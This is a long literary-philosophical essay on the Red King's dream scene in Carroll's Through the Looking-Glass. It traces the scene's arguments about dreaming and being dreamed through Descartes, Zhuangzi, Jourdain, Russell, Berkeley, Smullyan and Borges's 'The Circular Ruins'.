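# The Red King's dream: Lewis Carroll's scene of existing only in another's mind

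## Carroll's scene and the arguments in it

The Red King's dream is a scene in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* (1871), the sequel to *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* (1865). Carroll was the pen name of Charles Lutwidge Dodgson, who taught mathematics at Oxford. A girl named Alice climbs through the mirror above the drawing-room fireplace into a country where everyone is part of a chess game. She plays as a white pawn, crosses the board and becomes a queen on the eighth square. On the way, two brothers, Tweedledum and Tweedledee, show her the Red King asleep on the grass and tell her he is dreaming about her.

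The Tweedles' claim is that Alice exists only in the Red King's dream and would cease to exist if he woke. Logicians, philosophers, the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges and, more recently, people who write about computer simulation have drawn on the scene. It mixes three questions. Does Alice depend on the King, meaning that she exists only as long as he keeps her in existence? If so, is she unreal? And could she ever find out? The brothers switch between these questions without noticing, and Alice sometimes does too.

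### The sleeping King

Alice wants to leave the wood before dark, but the brothers have ignored her questions about the road and recited a long poem instead. Then she hears something like a steam-engine, which is the King snoring. He lies in an untidy heap in a tasselled night-cap, and she worries that he will catch cold.

In the Victorian Web's text of *Through the Looking-Glass, and What Alice Found There*, the argument begins when Tweedledee asks what the King is dreaming about. Alice says nobody can guess that. Tweedledee says the King is dreaming about her and asks where she would be if he stopped. Alice replies, "Where I am now, of course."

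This reply is better than it looks. People dream about absent friends, and those friends don't need the dreams in order to exist. If the King is dreaming about Alice, that alone doesn't show whether she needs him. Tweedledee has to add that she is *only* a thing in the dream, and he asserts without argument that she would be "nowhere" without it. Tweedledum supplies the memorable image: if the King woke, she would "go out -- bang! -- just like a candle!" Carroll had used the candle before, as a passing thought of Alice's own. In the first chapter of *Wonderland*, as she shrinks, she worries that she may end by going out like a candle and wonders what she would be like then.

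Alice then makes a standard reply to people who disparage a whole class of things, which is to ask whether they belong to it themselves. If she is only a sort of thing in the King's dream, what are they? "Ditto," says Tweedledum. "Ditto, ditto," cries Tweedledee. She presumably expected them either to back down or to claim an exemption, which they would have to explain. By including themselves, they make their position at least consistent, but they lose any authority they had, because a figure in a dream knows about the dreamer only what the dreamer dreams that it knows. If the Tweedles' claim is true, Tweedledee's assertion of it is no better evidence than Alice's denial.

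Tweedledee shouts his answer, and Alice hushes him in case he wakes the King. Carroll doesn't say whether she half believes the story by now or is just being polite to a sleeper. Tweedledum replies that it is no use her talking about waking the King when she is only one of the things in his dream.

Things in dreams do wake dreamers, as nightmares show, so this argument is weaker than it sounds. The King's position is also puzzling, because he is lying on the damp grass of the same wood as Alice. If the wood is part of his dream, then the King she sees is either a dreamed King, with the real one asleep somewhere else, or a dreamer who is somehow inside his own dream. Neither Alice nor the brothers raise this problem.

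Tweedledum then makes Alice cry by telling her, "You know very well you're not real." The brothers have already said that she depends on the King, and they now treat this as the same as not being real, without giving a reason.

### The tears

Alice insists that she is real and bursts into tears. Tweedledee remarks that crying won't make her any realler, which is true, but she soon finds a better use for the crying. She offers it as evidence. "If I wasn't real," she says, half laughing because it all seems so ridiculous, "I shouldn't be able to cry." Set out in steps:

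1. If I were not real, I could not cry.
2. I am crying.
3. Therefore I am real.

Alice's argument is a valid *modus tollens*. If she were not real, she could not cry; she is crying; therefore she is real. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise, and Tweedledum rejects the second by saying he hopes she doesn't suppose those are real tears. He doesn't deny that something wet is running down her face, only that it amounts to crying in the sense her argument needs.

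He has found a real weakness, because no single meaning of "cry" gives Alice both premises. If the word covers the crying that a dreamer sees people do in a dream, premise 1 is false, because an unreal person could cry in that sense. If it means shedding real tears, premise 1 is fine, but Alice cannot know premise 2 unless she already knows that she is real, which is what she is trying to prove.

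Tweedledum has only declined to grant Alice a premise, though, which does not show that she is unreal. He can respond the same way to any other evidence she offers. If she pinches herself, points to a bruise or remembers what she had for breakfast, he can ask whether she supposes the pinch, the bruise or the breakfast was real. A dream could contain a likeness of anything she notices.

Alice overlooks a possible counterexample to the Tweedles' claim that she exists only in the Red King's dream. In the first chapter, just after she comes through the mirror, she sees the chessmen walking about the hearth in pairs, including the Red King and Red Queen, so she existed while the King was seemingly awake. Tweedledum could reply that the King dreamed he was walking.

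A claim that fits every possible observation cannot be refuted, but no observation supports it either. The brothers have given Alice no reason to believe them, so it is reasonable for her to drop the argument. She decides that they are talking nonsense, dries her eyes and asks whether it is going to rain.

### The dish and the kitten

Alice returns to the idea at the start of chapter 8. A deafening noise of drums has died away, and the Lion and the Unicorn, whom she was serving with cake, have vanished. She supposes that she must have dreamed them, but the cake dish is still lying at her feet. So she wasn't dreaming, she tells herself, "unless—unless we're all part of the same dream." Here she raises Tweedledum's objection against her own evidence. The dish connects this moment with the last one, but it would also do so if both belonged to one long dream.

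Alice next says she hopes that the dream is hers and not the Red King's, because "I don't like belonging to another person's dream". She no longer argues about whether she is real, but objects to belonging to someone else.

Alice then suggests the only test of the Tweedles' claim, saying she has "a great mind to go and wake him, and see what happens!" If the claim is true, she will go out like a candle, as will the brothers by their own account, and nobody will be left to note the result. If she is still there afterwards, she has evidence against the claim, though a determined Tweedle could reply that the King had only dreamed of waking. The Red Knight gallops up shouting "Check!" before she can try it.

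In chapter 12 Alice is back in the drawing room with her kittens. The dream is over and she still exists, but she tells the black kitten that who dreamed it all is "a serious question". She says it must have been either herself or the Red King. He was part of her dream, but she was part of his dream too. Two people can dream about each other without any paradox; whether each could exist *only* in the other's dream is a harder puzzle, which Borges's readers will recognise. Alice appeals to the kitten, which she thinks was the Red Queen and so the King's wife, but it just starts licking its other paw. In the story's last sentence, Carroll asks the reader, "Which do *you* think it was?"

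### Dreaming and being dreamed

Alice's predicament is closely related to the dream argument, a much older philosophical argument that nothing in my experience proves I am not dreaming now. The best-known version is in René Descartes's *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641). Descartes is sitting by the fire in a winter dressing gown, and it seems absurd to doubt it. Yet he has often dreamt of sitting dressed by that fire while he was lying undressed in bed. He finds "no certain marks" that distinguish waking from dreaming, so the experience of sitting there does not prove that he is awake.

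Descartes thought that some beliefs survived this doubt. Two and three make five whether he is asleep or not, and to doubt beliefs like that he had to imagine a powerful demon bent on deceiving him. By the end of the book he also has a test for dreams, which generally don't connect with the rest of one's life without a break, as waking perceptions do. Alice's cake dish is a test of this sort. Thomas Hobbes objected at the time, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dreams and Dreaming* (2015) recounts, that one might merely dream of passing such a test, and Tweedledum could say the same to Alice.

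A much older text, from the Chinese philosopher Zhuangzi (fourth century BCE), is only a few lines long. In the English version titled *Zhuangzi's Butterfly Dream*, Zhuang Zhou dreams that he is a butterfly, flitting about as he pleases and knowing nothing of Zhuang Zhou. He wakes, "solid and unmistakable", and cannot tell whether he is a man who dreamt he was a butterfly or a butterfly now dreaming he is a man. Zhuangzi says there must be some distinction between the two, and calls this the Transformation of Things, but he doesn't try to prove that he is awake.

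Both men wrote long before Carroll, and Carroll's book mentions neither. They share a question with him only in part, and the difference matters for everything that later writers made of the scene. **Descartes and Zhuangzi worry that they are the dreamer. The brothers tell Alice that she is the one dreamed.**

If Descartes is dreaming, as he suspects he might be, there is no fire and no dressing gown, but he still exists, asleep in bed, and will wake. Zhuangzi's case looks closer to Alice's, but the butterfly dreams that it is Zhuang Zhou, so whoever is wondering about it now will wake as a butterfly. The Red King dreams about Alice rather than dreaming that he is Alice. If Tweedledum and Tweedledee are right, she isn't asleep anywhere, and she will cease to exist when the King wakes.

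So a test that would reassure Descartes may not help Alice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Thomas Grundmann proposed in 2002 that someone who notices themselves reflecting critically has good reason to think they are awake. Alice reflects critically all through the scene. At best this shows that she isn't asleep, but the brothers' claim is that she exists only in the Red King's dream.

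Descartes had a stronger argument than Alice's appeal to her tears. In the Second Meditation he argues that no deceiver could make him nothing for as long as he thinks that he is something. If Alice argued the same way, Tweedledum would no doubt ask whether she supposed those were real thoughts, but this reply is much weaker than his reply about her tears. A dreamed tear can look like a tear without being one, but it is hard to see what could be missing from a thought that seemed exactly like a thought to the person thinking it.

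It is hard to say who that person is. Norman Malcolm argued in the 1950s that someone who has feelings in a dream need not have them while asleep, just as someone who climbs a mountain in a dream need not climb one while asleep. Most philosophers now disagree, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the evidence from sleep laboratories that dreams are experiences. But these experiences are the dreamer's, so if there is real distress in the wood, it might be the King's, and Alice only the form it takes in his dream.

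Even if Alice wins that point as well, she would have proved only that she exists now. A candle exists too, until someone blows it out. She could be real and still need the King in order to exist. Idealists, who hold that what exists is mental or depends on being in a mind, accept this kind of dependence for tables and chairs without calling them unreal, so Tweedledum would need an argument against them to show that Alice's dependence makes her unreal.

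### What Carroll intended

There is little evidence about Carroll's own view, and much of it concerns dreams in general. On 9 February 1856, fifteen years before the book, he wrote in his diary that we often dream "without the least suspicion of unreality". He wondered whether we might sometimes define insanity as an inability to tell waking life from sleeping life. So he took seriously the doubt behind Descartes's dream argument, that one might be dreaming without knowing it. But in this entry he did not raise the possibility that one might be a figure in someone else's dream.

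*The snoring Red King*, Ray Dyer's commentary on John Tenniel's illustration of the sleeper, collects further signs of Carroll's interest in dreams. Carroll's 1864 draft of the first Alice story had her older sister musing "in a dream within a dream, as it were", a phrase he cut before publication. He owned the poems of Edgar Allan Poe, who wrote "A Dream Within a Dream". *Through the Looking-Glass* closes with a poem whose last line is "Life, what is it but a dream?" This line goes further than Alice does, since it would put the drawing room inside a dream along with the wood. But it ends an elegy for a summer long past and names no dreamer, so it would be rash to read a theory into it. Dyer also says that the King is "undoubtedly another avatar of Lewis Carroll", which is possible, but a long-standing interest in dreams isn't enough to make it certain.

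The draft chapter titles are better evidence. Martin Gardner, the editor of *The Annotated Alice*, described an early table of contents for the book in the Lewis Carroll Society of North America's *Knight Letter* (2006). The document, now at Harvard, gives the last chapter as "Whose Dream Was It?" The published title, "Which Dreamed It?", narrows the question to two possible dreamers, but both titles are questions, so Carroll had the uncertainty in mind while he was still planning the book. In June 1864 he had told the playwright Tom Taylor that the whole of *Wonderland* was a dream and that he did not want this revealed until the end, where Alice's sister wakes her and settles the matter. In the sequel he used a dream again but deliberately left it unclear who was dreaming.

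Carroll printed a chess diagram and a list of moves at the front of the book. Standard Ebooks' *The Chess Game* gives the position in modern notation, with the Red King starting on e4, and he never moves during the game. Alice meets the brothers on d4, the square next to his. On the eleventh and last move, Alice, now a queen, captures the Red Queen on e8 and checkmates the Red King. The capture puts him in check along the file, White's other pieces cover every square he could flee to, and Red has no piece left that can block. In the story, this capture is when Alice seizes the Red Queen and shakes her into a kitten, and so wakes up.

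Carroll certainly meant the game to end with the Red King's checkmate. In a preface dated Christmas 1896, which the Victorian Web reprints, he insists that the mate is strictly in accordance with the laws of the game. The mate might also end the King's dream, so that Alice goes out of the looking-glass world as Tweedledum foretold. But Carroll does not say there that it wakes the King, and the narrative does not mention the King at that point. The timing fits equally well if the dream was Alice's, because everything in it, including the chess game, would stop when she woke.

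The chess game is also too imprecise to contain a hidden solution. Roger Scowen points out in *Lewis Carroll and Chess* that Red and White don't take turns, which Carroll only half admitted. Red makes just three real moves in the entire list. Scowen also quotes Alice Hargreaves, born Alice Liddell, the girl to whom Carroll first told these stories. She recalled that the ones about chessmen date from the time when she and her sisters "were excitedly learning chess".

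## Logicians and philosophers on the scene, 1911 to 1982

Logicians took up the Red King's dream early, and as a joke. In October 1911 the journal *The Monist* printed the first part of a parody of Bertrand Russell by Philip Jourdain, a historian of mathematics who had studied with Russell at Cambridge. Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had just published the first volume of *Principia Mathematica*, their attempt to derive mathematics from logic. More of the parody followed in January 1916, and Jourdain (1918) collected the pieces in a book, *The Philosophy of Mr. B*rtr*nd R*ss*ll*, with an appendix of quotations, many from Carroll.

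### The Tweedles as idealists

Jourdain pretends to be editing the papers of a late Mr. R*ss*ll, whom Anti-Suffragists have torn to pieces. The first chapter groups Tweedledee with Leibniz as someone who holds that all of logic reduces to the law of identity, that whatever is, is. Jourdain cites Tweedledee's remark, shortly before he shows Alice the King, "as it isn't, it ain't. That's logic." Jourdain adds that idealists like Tweedledum and Tweedledee explicitly accept this law and the law of excluded middle, on which a statement is either true or not.

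Appendix F, "Idealists and the Laws of Logic", prints a shortened version of the scene. It skips from Tweedledum's "Ditto" to where he tells Alice she isn't real, and it stops when she begins to cry. Jourdain therefore leaves out her argument from the tears, the one piece of formal reasoning in the conversation. He adds two passages about the White Knight, whose mind goes on working wherever his body is. The Knight says that his song either brings tears to people's eyes or doesn't, another example of the law of excluded middle.

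Jourdain's joke targets the view that logic describes how minds work, which some people drew from the old name for its principles, "laws of thought". Citing the German logician Gottlob Frege, he replies that whether something is true does not depend on how many people believe it. He says he once asked a maid whether her mistress was at home, and she answered that she *thought* her mistress was in unless she was out. But that is true whatever the maid thinks. Only "savages, idealists, and people who are too hungry to think", he says, confuse an apple with the eating of it. He concludes that logic would be just as true if there were no minds, although nobody would know it.

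The brothers do behave as he describes. When Alice argues from her tears, Tweedledum attacks a premise. He never suggests that the King might dream her a different logic, in which the conclusion wouldn't follow. His own position also needs a truth that still holds after the dream ends. He tells Alice what would happen if the King woke, and if that were true only because the King was dreaming it, she would learn nothing from it about what happens once the King stops dreaming.

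An idealist could still accept excluded middle without accepting that it would hold in a universe without minds. Someone who thinks that God's mind exists necessarily will deny that there could be such a universe. Jourdain's point about belief shows that no person's opinion makes a statement true, but he wants to show that truth doesn't depend on any mind at all.

Another chapter of the parody bears on Alice's question to the brothers, "what are *you*?", though Jourdain doesn't make the connection. He quotes the "vicious-circle principle" from *Principia*: whatever involves all of a collection must not be one of the collection. When a sceptic says that he knows nothing, the usual retort is to ask whether he knows *that*. Whitehead and Russell thought the retort fallacious, because the sceptic's sentence has no meaning until he limits it to a collection that excludes the sentence itself. Alice's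 retort looks similar, but the brothers don't need this defence, because their claim covers people and things in the wood, not statements. Tweedledee can include himself without creating a vicious circle, just as a sailor can when he says that everyone aboard is wet.

### Russell's two remarks

The real Russell discussed the scene on the radio. In *Lewis Carroll* (1942), he, the poet and critic Mark Van Doren and the short-story writer Katherine Anne Porter discussed whether the Alice books still suited children. Porter had found *Wonderland* a horror story as a girl. Russell had known both books by heart as a boy and never felt any horror, but he now wanted to label *Wonderland* "For Adults Only" because he thought its metaphysical and logical points would only confuse the young.

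Van Doren asked whether philosophers valued the books for anything beyond light relief. Russell answered that the most instructive things are mostly jokes, and he gave the Red King's dream as his example, without quoting it. He called it "a very instructive discussion from a philosophical point of view" and added, "if it were not put humorously, we should find it too painful." When Van Doren asked whether it contained a point of its own or only illustrated one, Russell said it did contain one, but he changed the subject to Carroll's logic puzzles and never said what the point was.

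A few minutes later Van Doren asked about Carroll's standing in logic and mathematics. Russell replied that the Alice books contained nothing "that could conceivably be thought a contribution", only "pleasant illustrations for those who don't want to be thought too heavy."

The two remarks are mostly consistent. Van Doren's later question was about logic and mathematics, and a scene can raise a good question about existence without proving a theorem. The word "only" is harder to reconcile with Russell's earlier "yes", but he was speaking without preparation, so neither word is strong evidence of his view.

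Russell thought Carroll's best work in logic was two puzzles in the journal *Mind*, and he retold one in a broadcast. Allen, Brown and Carr keep a barber's shop, and one of them must always be in. So if Allen is out, then if Brown is out, Carr is in. But Brown has been ill and goes out only with Carr, so if Brown is out, Carr is out. One of the characters concludes that Allen can never leave, because Carr would then have to be both in and out whenever Brown was out, which is impossible. Russell called this a fallacy but didn't say where it lay. In the logic of *Principia*, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Both statements about Carr are therefore true when Brown is in, so Allen can go out whenever Brown stays in.

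In the dream scene, Tweedledum says that if the King wakes, Alice will go out like a candle. Alice says that if he wakes, she will be where she is now. On the same *Principia* reading of "if", both are right if the King never wakes, although they plainly disagree. They are arguing about what *would* happen if he woke, so stating the Tweedles' claim properly requires a stronger conditional. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis gave the best-known accounts of such conditionals in 1968 and 1973.

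### Berkeley, Johnson and the stone

Jourdain didn't say what sort of idealists the brothers were, but Martin Gardner's note on the scene in *The Annotated Alice* (1960) has them defending George Berkeley, the eighteenth-century Irish philosopher and bishop. The note compares Alice to Samuel Johnson, who thought he could refute Berkeley by kicking a large stone. In a 2005 interview, which *Martin Gardner's Annotated Alice* quotes, Gardner said the book had sold more than a million copies, so many readers have met the scene with this comparison beside it.

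Berkeley held that no material things exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Berkeley*, he meant things that exist independently of anything that thinks or perceives. He accepted that there are stones, but thought a stone is a collection of ideas, such as a grey colour, a rough shape and a hardness against the boot. The University of Western Ontario's lecture notes, *Berkeley Principles 1-7, 25-33, 89, 135-156*, stress that we don't make these ideas up, as we do when we imagine something. God imposes them on us with great regularity, so although a thing in your pocket doesn't exist independently of all perception, you can count on having new ideas of it when you reach in.

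Johnson's kick didn't refute Berkeley, who also expected the stone to resist and the toe to hurt, and differed from Johnson only about what a stone is. Alice's tears don't refute Tweedledum either, and to that extent Gardner's comparison is a good one. But Berkeley would have told Alice that her tears were real, because she doesn't invent them at will and they are wet and run downwards like anybody else's. Tweedledum thinks that tears in a mind can't be real tears, and Berkeley disagreed.

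The King is also a poor stand-in for God. Berkeley's God produces ideas in an order reliable enough for people to do science. In the looking-glass world, a shop turns into a rowing boat around Alice, and the knitting needles in her hands turn into oars. Berkeley treats that kind of disorder as a sign of dreaming, so he could agree with the brothers that the wood is a dream and still think the drawing room at home is real.

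The comparison with Berkeley fails for Alice herself. Berkeley divided the world into minds and the ideas they have, and he held that ideas are passive and cannot perceive anything. Alice sees the King, hears him snore and worries about his catching cold, so she is a mind, and a mind cannot be an idea in another mind, even God's. In Berkeley's view she does depend on God, who made her and could annihilate her. But Berkeley rejected the theory that the soul is a thin flame, easily dispersed, which is roughly what Tweedledum implies when he says Alice would go out like a candle. The Tweedles' claim is therefore stronger than Berkeley's idealism, because it places Alice herself in a mind, along with the grass and the night-cap.

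Tweedledum and Tweedledee can defend their claim that Alice exists only in the Red King's dream in two ways. They can say that she perceives nothing, like a face in a painting. But then nobody in the wood is upset, and it makes no sense for Tweedledum to tell her "You know very well you're not real", since she knows nothing. Or they can say that dreaming can produce a real perceiver. Berkeley would call that impossible, and the brothers don't explain how a sleeper might do it.

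Carroll's narrator treats Alice as a perceiver. Forster (2019), in *Who is the Red King?*, searched both books for verbs such as "think" and "believe", and concluded that the narrator almost never reports what anyone else is thinking or feeling. He noticed one clear exception, a king who introduces Alice "in the hope of" distracting a messenger, and suggested from it that the Red King is Carroll himself. That king is the White King, however, so the passage does not support his suggestion about the Red King. If anything, the wider pattern favours Alice as the dreamer, because we would expect it if the other characters were figures in her dream.

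### "I think, therefore I am"

If Alice is a perceiver, Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" is a better argument that she exists than her tears are, since she would be thinking even if she doubted that she was.

The argument works only for the person who makes it, though. A novelist can give the words to a character who never existed, and the King could dream of a girl who recited them, so the brothers would learn nothing from hearing Alice say them. If she is thinking, she has evidence that they can't check.

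Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, an eighteenth-century German physicist, thought even this claimed too much. In his view, Descartes was entitled to say only that thinking is going on, as we say that there is lightning, because the word "I" assumes a thinker. For most people this is a minor objection, since nobody else is around to do their thinking. It matters more for Alice, because the Red King, snoring a few feet away, might be doing hers.

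Suppose Alice can answer Lichtenberg, and it is she who thinks. Then she exists, but by Descartes's own reasoning she may still need the King. In the Third Meditation, already certain that he exists, Descartes observes that having existed a moment ago doesn't guarantee that he exists now. Something has to preserve him from one moment to the next. He looks for a power in himself that could do this, finds none, and concludes that he depends on some other being.

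Descartes goes on to argue that this being is God, so he would not have accepted the Red King in that role. But he saw no conflict between being certain that he existed and needing something else to keep him in existence. Tweedledum would have to take back only "you're not real". He could accept Alice's "I am" and still maintain that she would go out like a candle if the King woke.

### What the sleeping King believes

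While the questions above concern what Alice can know, the American logician Raymond Smullyan asked about the King. His *Alice in Puzzle-Land* (1982), a collection of eighty-eight puzzles and paradoxes, uses Carroll's characters in logic problems. One features the sleeping King but leaves out the brothers' claim about him. Indumathi's *Alice in Puzzleland* retells it with the White Queen as the speaker. Everything the Red King believes is false while he is asleep and true while he is awake. At ten o'clock last night he believed that he and the Red Queen were both asleep. The problem is to work out whether the Red Queen was asleep.

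1. Suppose the King was awake. Then his belief was true, so he was asleep, which contradicts the supposition. So he was asleep.
2. Since he was asleep, his belief was false, and it is not the case that both of them were asleep.
3. He was asleep, so the Queen must have been awake.

A follow-up puzzle extends the rule to the Queen. At eleven o'clock the King believed that she was asleep, and the puzzle is to work out whether she believed he was asleep or awake. If the King was awake, he was right and she was asleep. If he was asleep, he was wrong and she was awake. So exactly one of them was asleep. If it was the Queen, all her beliefs were false, so she wrongly believed that the King was asleep. If it was the King, she was awake and rightly believed that he was asleep. Indumathi works through these cases to show that she believed he was asleep either way. The information in the puzzle isn't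 enough to determine which of them was dreaming.

The rule also implies that the King can never believe "I am asleep." The belief would be true if he held it while asleep, when all his beliefs are false, and false if he held it while awake, when all his beliefs are true. He can believe "I am awake" in either state, truly when awake and falsely when asleep. So whenever he has an opinion on the matter, it is that he is awake, and having that opinion doesn't tell him whether he is, which is the conclusion of the dream argument.

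The King can't use arithmetic to tell whether he is asleep. A visitor who found that he believed two and two to be five would know that he was asleep, but the King himself would think the sum correct. He can't reason from the puzzle's rule either, because the rule is true and he believes nothing true while asleep. He can't even believe that he exists, so he can't use Descartes's argument until he wakes. In lucid dreams, people know that they are dreaming, so the puzzle simplifies the real doubt about whether one is dreaming.

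The King's ten o'clock belief was that he and the Queen were both asleep, yet he could not believe that he was asleep. Smullyan (1982), in *Alicja w Krainie Zagadek*, the Polish translation of the book, has a chapter about such minds. In it Humpty Dumpty describes a "Looking-Glass Logician", who is sincere and believes every false statement and no true one. If he believes that the Red King is asleep, then the King is awake. The statement that the King and Queen are both asleep is therefore false, so the Logician must believe it. But he need not believe that the Queen is asleep, because that might be true. He also believes that the King is both asleep and awake, since that is false too.

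The Logician accepts a contradiction, but Alice can still use the ordinary rules of logic to work out exactly what he believes. These rules are not laws of thought, since he doesn't think by them. Jourdain had argued that logic doesn't describe how minds work, and Smullyan's puzzles depend on logic applying even to minds that violate it.

Smullyan's sleeper is very different from Tweedledum's, though. If Smullyan's King believes in his sleep that a girl is standing beside him, there is no girl. Tweedledum's King cannot be wrong in that way, because his dreaming puts her there. Smullyan's puzzle is about a sleeper who misjudges a world he did not make, so its solution does not bear on the Tweedles' claim. Smullyan returns to dreaming in the last two chapters. According to Gardner's introduction, the book ends with the Red King asking Alice a question about dreams, which Smullyan, like Carroll,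 doesn't answer.

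## Borges and the dreamer who is dreamed

In *The Circular Ruins*, Jorge Luis Borges reversed the scene by following the dreamer, a man who dreams a son into existence and then discovers that someone else is dreaming him. The story first appeared in the Buenos Aires magazine *Sur* in December 1940, and Borges collected it in a book in 1941.

Borges quotes Carroll directly in the story's epigraph, which is the first half of a question Tweedledee asks Alice, "And if he left off dreaming about you …". He omits the second half, which asks where she supposes she would be. Phalanx's *Las Ruinas Circulares*, a Spanish text with English between the lines, credits the epigraph to chapter VI of *Through the Looking-Glass*, but it comes from chapter IV, so someone transposed the numerals. Borges also helped to edit an anthology of fantastic literature, and Edhasa's edition lists its extract from Carroll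 as "El sueño del Rey" (*sueño* means both "sleep" and "dream").

### The son

A grey man lands at night at a circular temple that fire destroyed long ago. He has come to dream a man in every detail and "impose him on reality". He could not give his name or say anything about his earlier life if asked. A first-time reader will probably attribute this to his concentration.

The dreamer begins by dreaming a lecture theatre full of students. He finds he can expect nothing from those who accept whatever he teaches. The ones who sometimes contradict him are more promising, because they already exist to a slightly greater degree. He keeps one boy, but then cannot sleep and weeps with anger.

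On his second attempt, the dreamer starts with a beating heart and works outwards, reaching the skeleton and the eyelids within a year. The finished youth cannot stand or open his eyes. The god of the temple, whose name is Fire, promises in a dream to bring him to life, so that every creature except Fire and the dreamer will take him for flesh and blood. The dreamer teaches his dreamed son for two years and tests him in the world by ordering him to put a flag on a distant peak. The next day the flag is there. The dreamer then wipes the son's memory of his apprenticeship, so that he will think himself an ordinary man, and sends him to serve at another ruined temple.

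Years later, two boatmen tell the father about a man who can walk on fire without burning. He fears that his son will wonder about this and work out what he is. Soon a forest fire surrounds the ruins. The father decides that death has come to release him from his labours and walks into the flames, which don't hurt him. He understands, "with relief, with humiliation, with terror", that someone else is dreaming him.

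### A test that Alice never had

Tweedledum dismissed Alice's tears as part of the dream. The fire could be part of a dream too, but the grey man can still learn from it because fire in his world burns ordinary people and spares phantoms. He knows this because the god told him, and the boatmen's report supported it. In Carroll's wood everybody is "ditto", equally part of the dream, so a test would have no difference to detect.

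His reasoning has the same form as Alice's:

1. If I were flesh and blood, fire would burn me.
2. It doesn't burn me.
3. Therefore I am not flesh and blood.

This is valid, but he has much less evidence for his other conclusion, that someone is dreaming him. He knows of only one other person whom fire doesn't burn, and he learned the explanation from a god in a dream. The same god might instead be protecting a loyal priest. Most readers accept the conclusion because the narrator writes that he "understood" it.

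A milder test, such as a pinch, would have misled the man in Borges's story into thinking he was solid, because plants on the river bank had cut him when he landed and he had bled. He had also wept, even though he was dreamed. Alice's first premise was that she could not cry if she weren't real, so either that premise is false or a dreamed man can be real.

If the brothers were right, Alice would not have survived waking the King to find out. By contrast, if the grey man is a phantom, he survives his test and finds out, but if he is an ordinary man, he burns to death.

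The son also depends on his dreamer less strictly than Alice is supposed to depend on the King. The grey man wakes every day without ending his son's existence. Early on, he thinks his son "will not exist if I do not go to him", but after the son leaves, he either stops dreaming or dreams as other men do, and the son lives on. Some tie remains, because the father's perceptions grow paler as they nourish the son. If the son still needs him, the father's walk into the fire might have killed them both. He seems never to think of this, although he has long worried that the son might learn that he is a dream.

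### Terror and relief

The King sleeps through the scene and may not know that he has made anyone. Borges's dreamer chooses to make his son, loves him and deceives him for what he believes is the son's own good. The dreamer thinks it would be an incomparable humiliation to be a projection of another man's dream. Tweedledum also looks down on things in dreams, but he tells Alice so directly.

The man's humiliation and terror at the end are therefore easy to understand. His relief is harder to understand, because he had already accepted death. González (2025) tries to explain it in *Escisión y circularidad, o el doble sueño que confunde*. He thinks the story shows that dreams are solid enough to make a world, whereas earlier critics took it to show that the physical world is unreal. He argues that a dream is real for the person in it, though it may be unreal for the person who has it. On this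 reading, the man is relieved to find himself in an order of indestructible ideas, and terrified because he has no freedom in it. In support, González cites an essay in which Borges wrote that our fate is frightening because it is irreversible, not because it is unreal.

González compares the story with *Don Quixote*, not with Carroll, but his explanation of the terror also fits Alice's complaint in chapter 8 about belonging to someone else.

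In *Nights of the Magician*, Jaeck takes the opposite view, that dream and reality in the story are indistinguishable and differ only relatively. Jaeck quotes Don Smulian, who wrote in 1989 that the hazy border between dream and reality in both Carroll and Borges "challenges the belief that a tangible reality exists". Jaeck also quotes Didier Jaén, who suggested in 1992 that Borges sets a looking-glass world beside the real one to make the two seem equal.

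Jaeck's claim conflicts with the plot, since fire does distinguish the son from other men. Smulian's conclusion that nothing is tangible is also too strong. If Alice can't tell whether she is in a dream, she doesn't know which things are tangible, but some still could be.

Borges gives these critics some support. In the foreword to the 1941 collection, which he reprinted in *Ficciones*, he remarks that everything in "The Circular Ruins" is unreal. But he is briefly describing what kind of story each one is, and in the same sentence he mentions a different sort of unreality in another story, so it would be a mistake to build a theory on the remark.

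González overreaches too. He argues that dreams must be more real than things because fire destroys things but cannot destroy dreams. But fire cannot destroy shadows either, and they are not more real than things. He also calls the grey man eternal, although the epigraph is a reminder that his dreamer might leave off dreaming. These objections don't affect his more modest point that a dreamed man can bleed, weep and bring up a son, and that it is odd to call someone who does all this unreal. In an essay for the bookseller Powell's, Henry Eliot writes that the man is "no more real than his own creation", which is true but also means that the son is no less real than his father.

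Jaeck also suggests that the son may have felt the relief first. He walks on fire boldly, perhaps because he has realised that nothing can destroy a mere appearance, in which case his father worried needlessly.

### The chain

In Borges's story, an unknown dreamer dreams the grey man, who dreams the son. Borges doesn't say whether anyone is dreaming the unknown dreamer, but he gives hints. The grey man sometimes feels that all this has happened before, and he doesn't remember his earlier life, just as his son doesn't remember his apprenticeship. It is natural to extend the chain upwards, with each dreamer dreamed by another and no first dreamer. Borges describes a similar chain in his poem "Chess", which González quotes. God moves the player, who moves the piece, and Borges ends by asking what god behind God begins it all.

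A distinction that Thomas Aquinas drew in the thirteenth century helps in judging whether such a regress is possible. He saw no contradiction in a line of fathers and sons that goes back for ever, because a son can live on after his father dies. But when a hand pushes a stone with a stick, the stone moves only while the hand does. He thought a series of this second kind must have a first member, because the later members have no power of their own to pass on.

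On the Tweedles' account, Alice is like the stone, since she lasts only while the King dreams. If another sleeper must dream the King on the same terms, and so on without end, every dreamer depends for existence on another who is just as dependent. Aquinas would say that none of them could then exist. A character in David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779) gives the best-known reply, which is that if each member of a series has a cause, nothing is left to explain. Philosophers still disagree about this. But the grey man's son survives when his father stops dreaming him, so he is more like an ordinary son, and an endless series of such dreamers is easier to accept than an endless series of Red Kings.

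González rejects the idea of a chain of dreamers. He thinks the three dreamers are one self that has split, and he reads "unanimous" in the opening sentence's "unanimous night" as "one soul." He also quotes an interview in which Borges said that he had never created a character and was always writing about himself. Borges may well have drawn his characters from himself, but the idea of a single self fits the plot less well, because the father already knows what he dreads his son will discover.

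### The circle

Carroll's scene has only two dreamers, but in *The Annotated Alice* Gardner noted "an odd sort of infinite regress" in it, since Alice dreams of the King, who is dreaming of Alice, and so on, "like two mirrors facing each other". Owen Crawley quotes the remark in The Nabokovian's *VN and Pale Fire, Martin Gardner and Annotated Alice* and asks whether it influenced Vladimir Nabokov's *Pale Fire* (1962), in which readers can wonder whether the poet invented his commentator or the commentator invented the poet. Crawley admits that his evidence is circumstantial.

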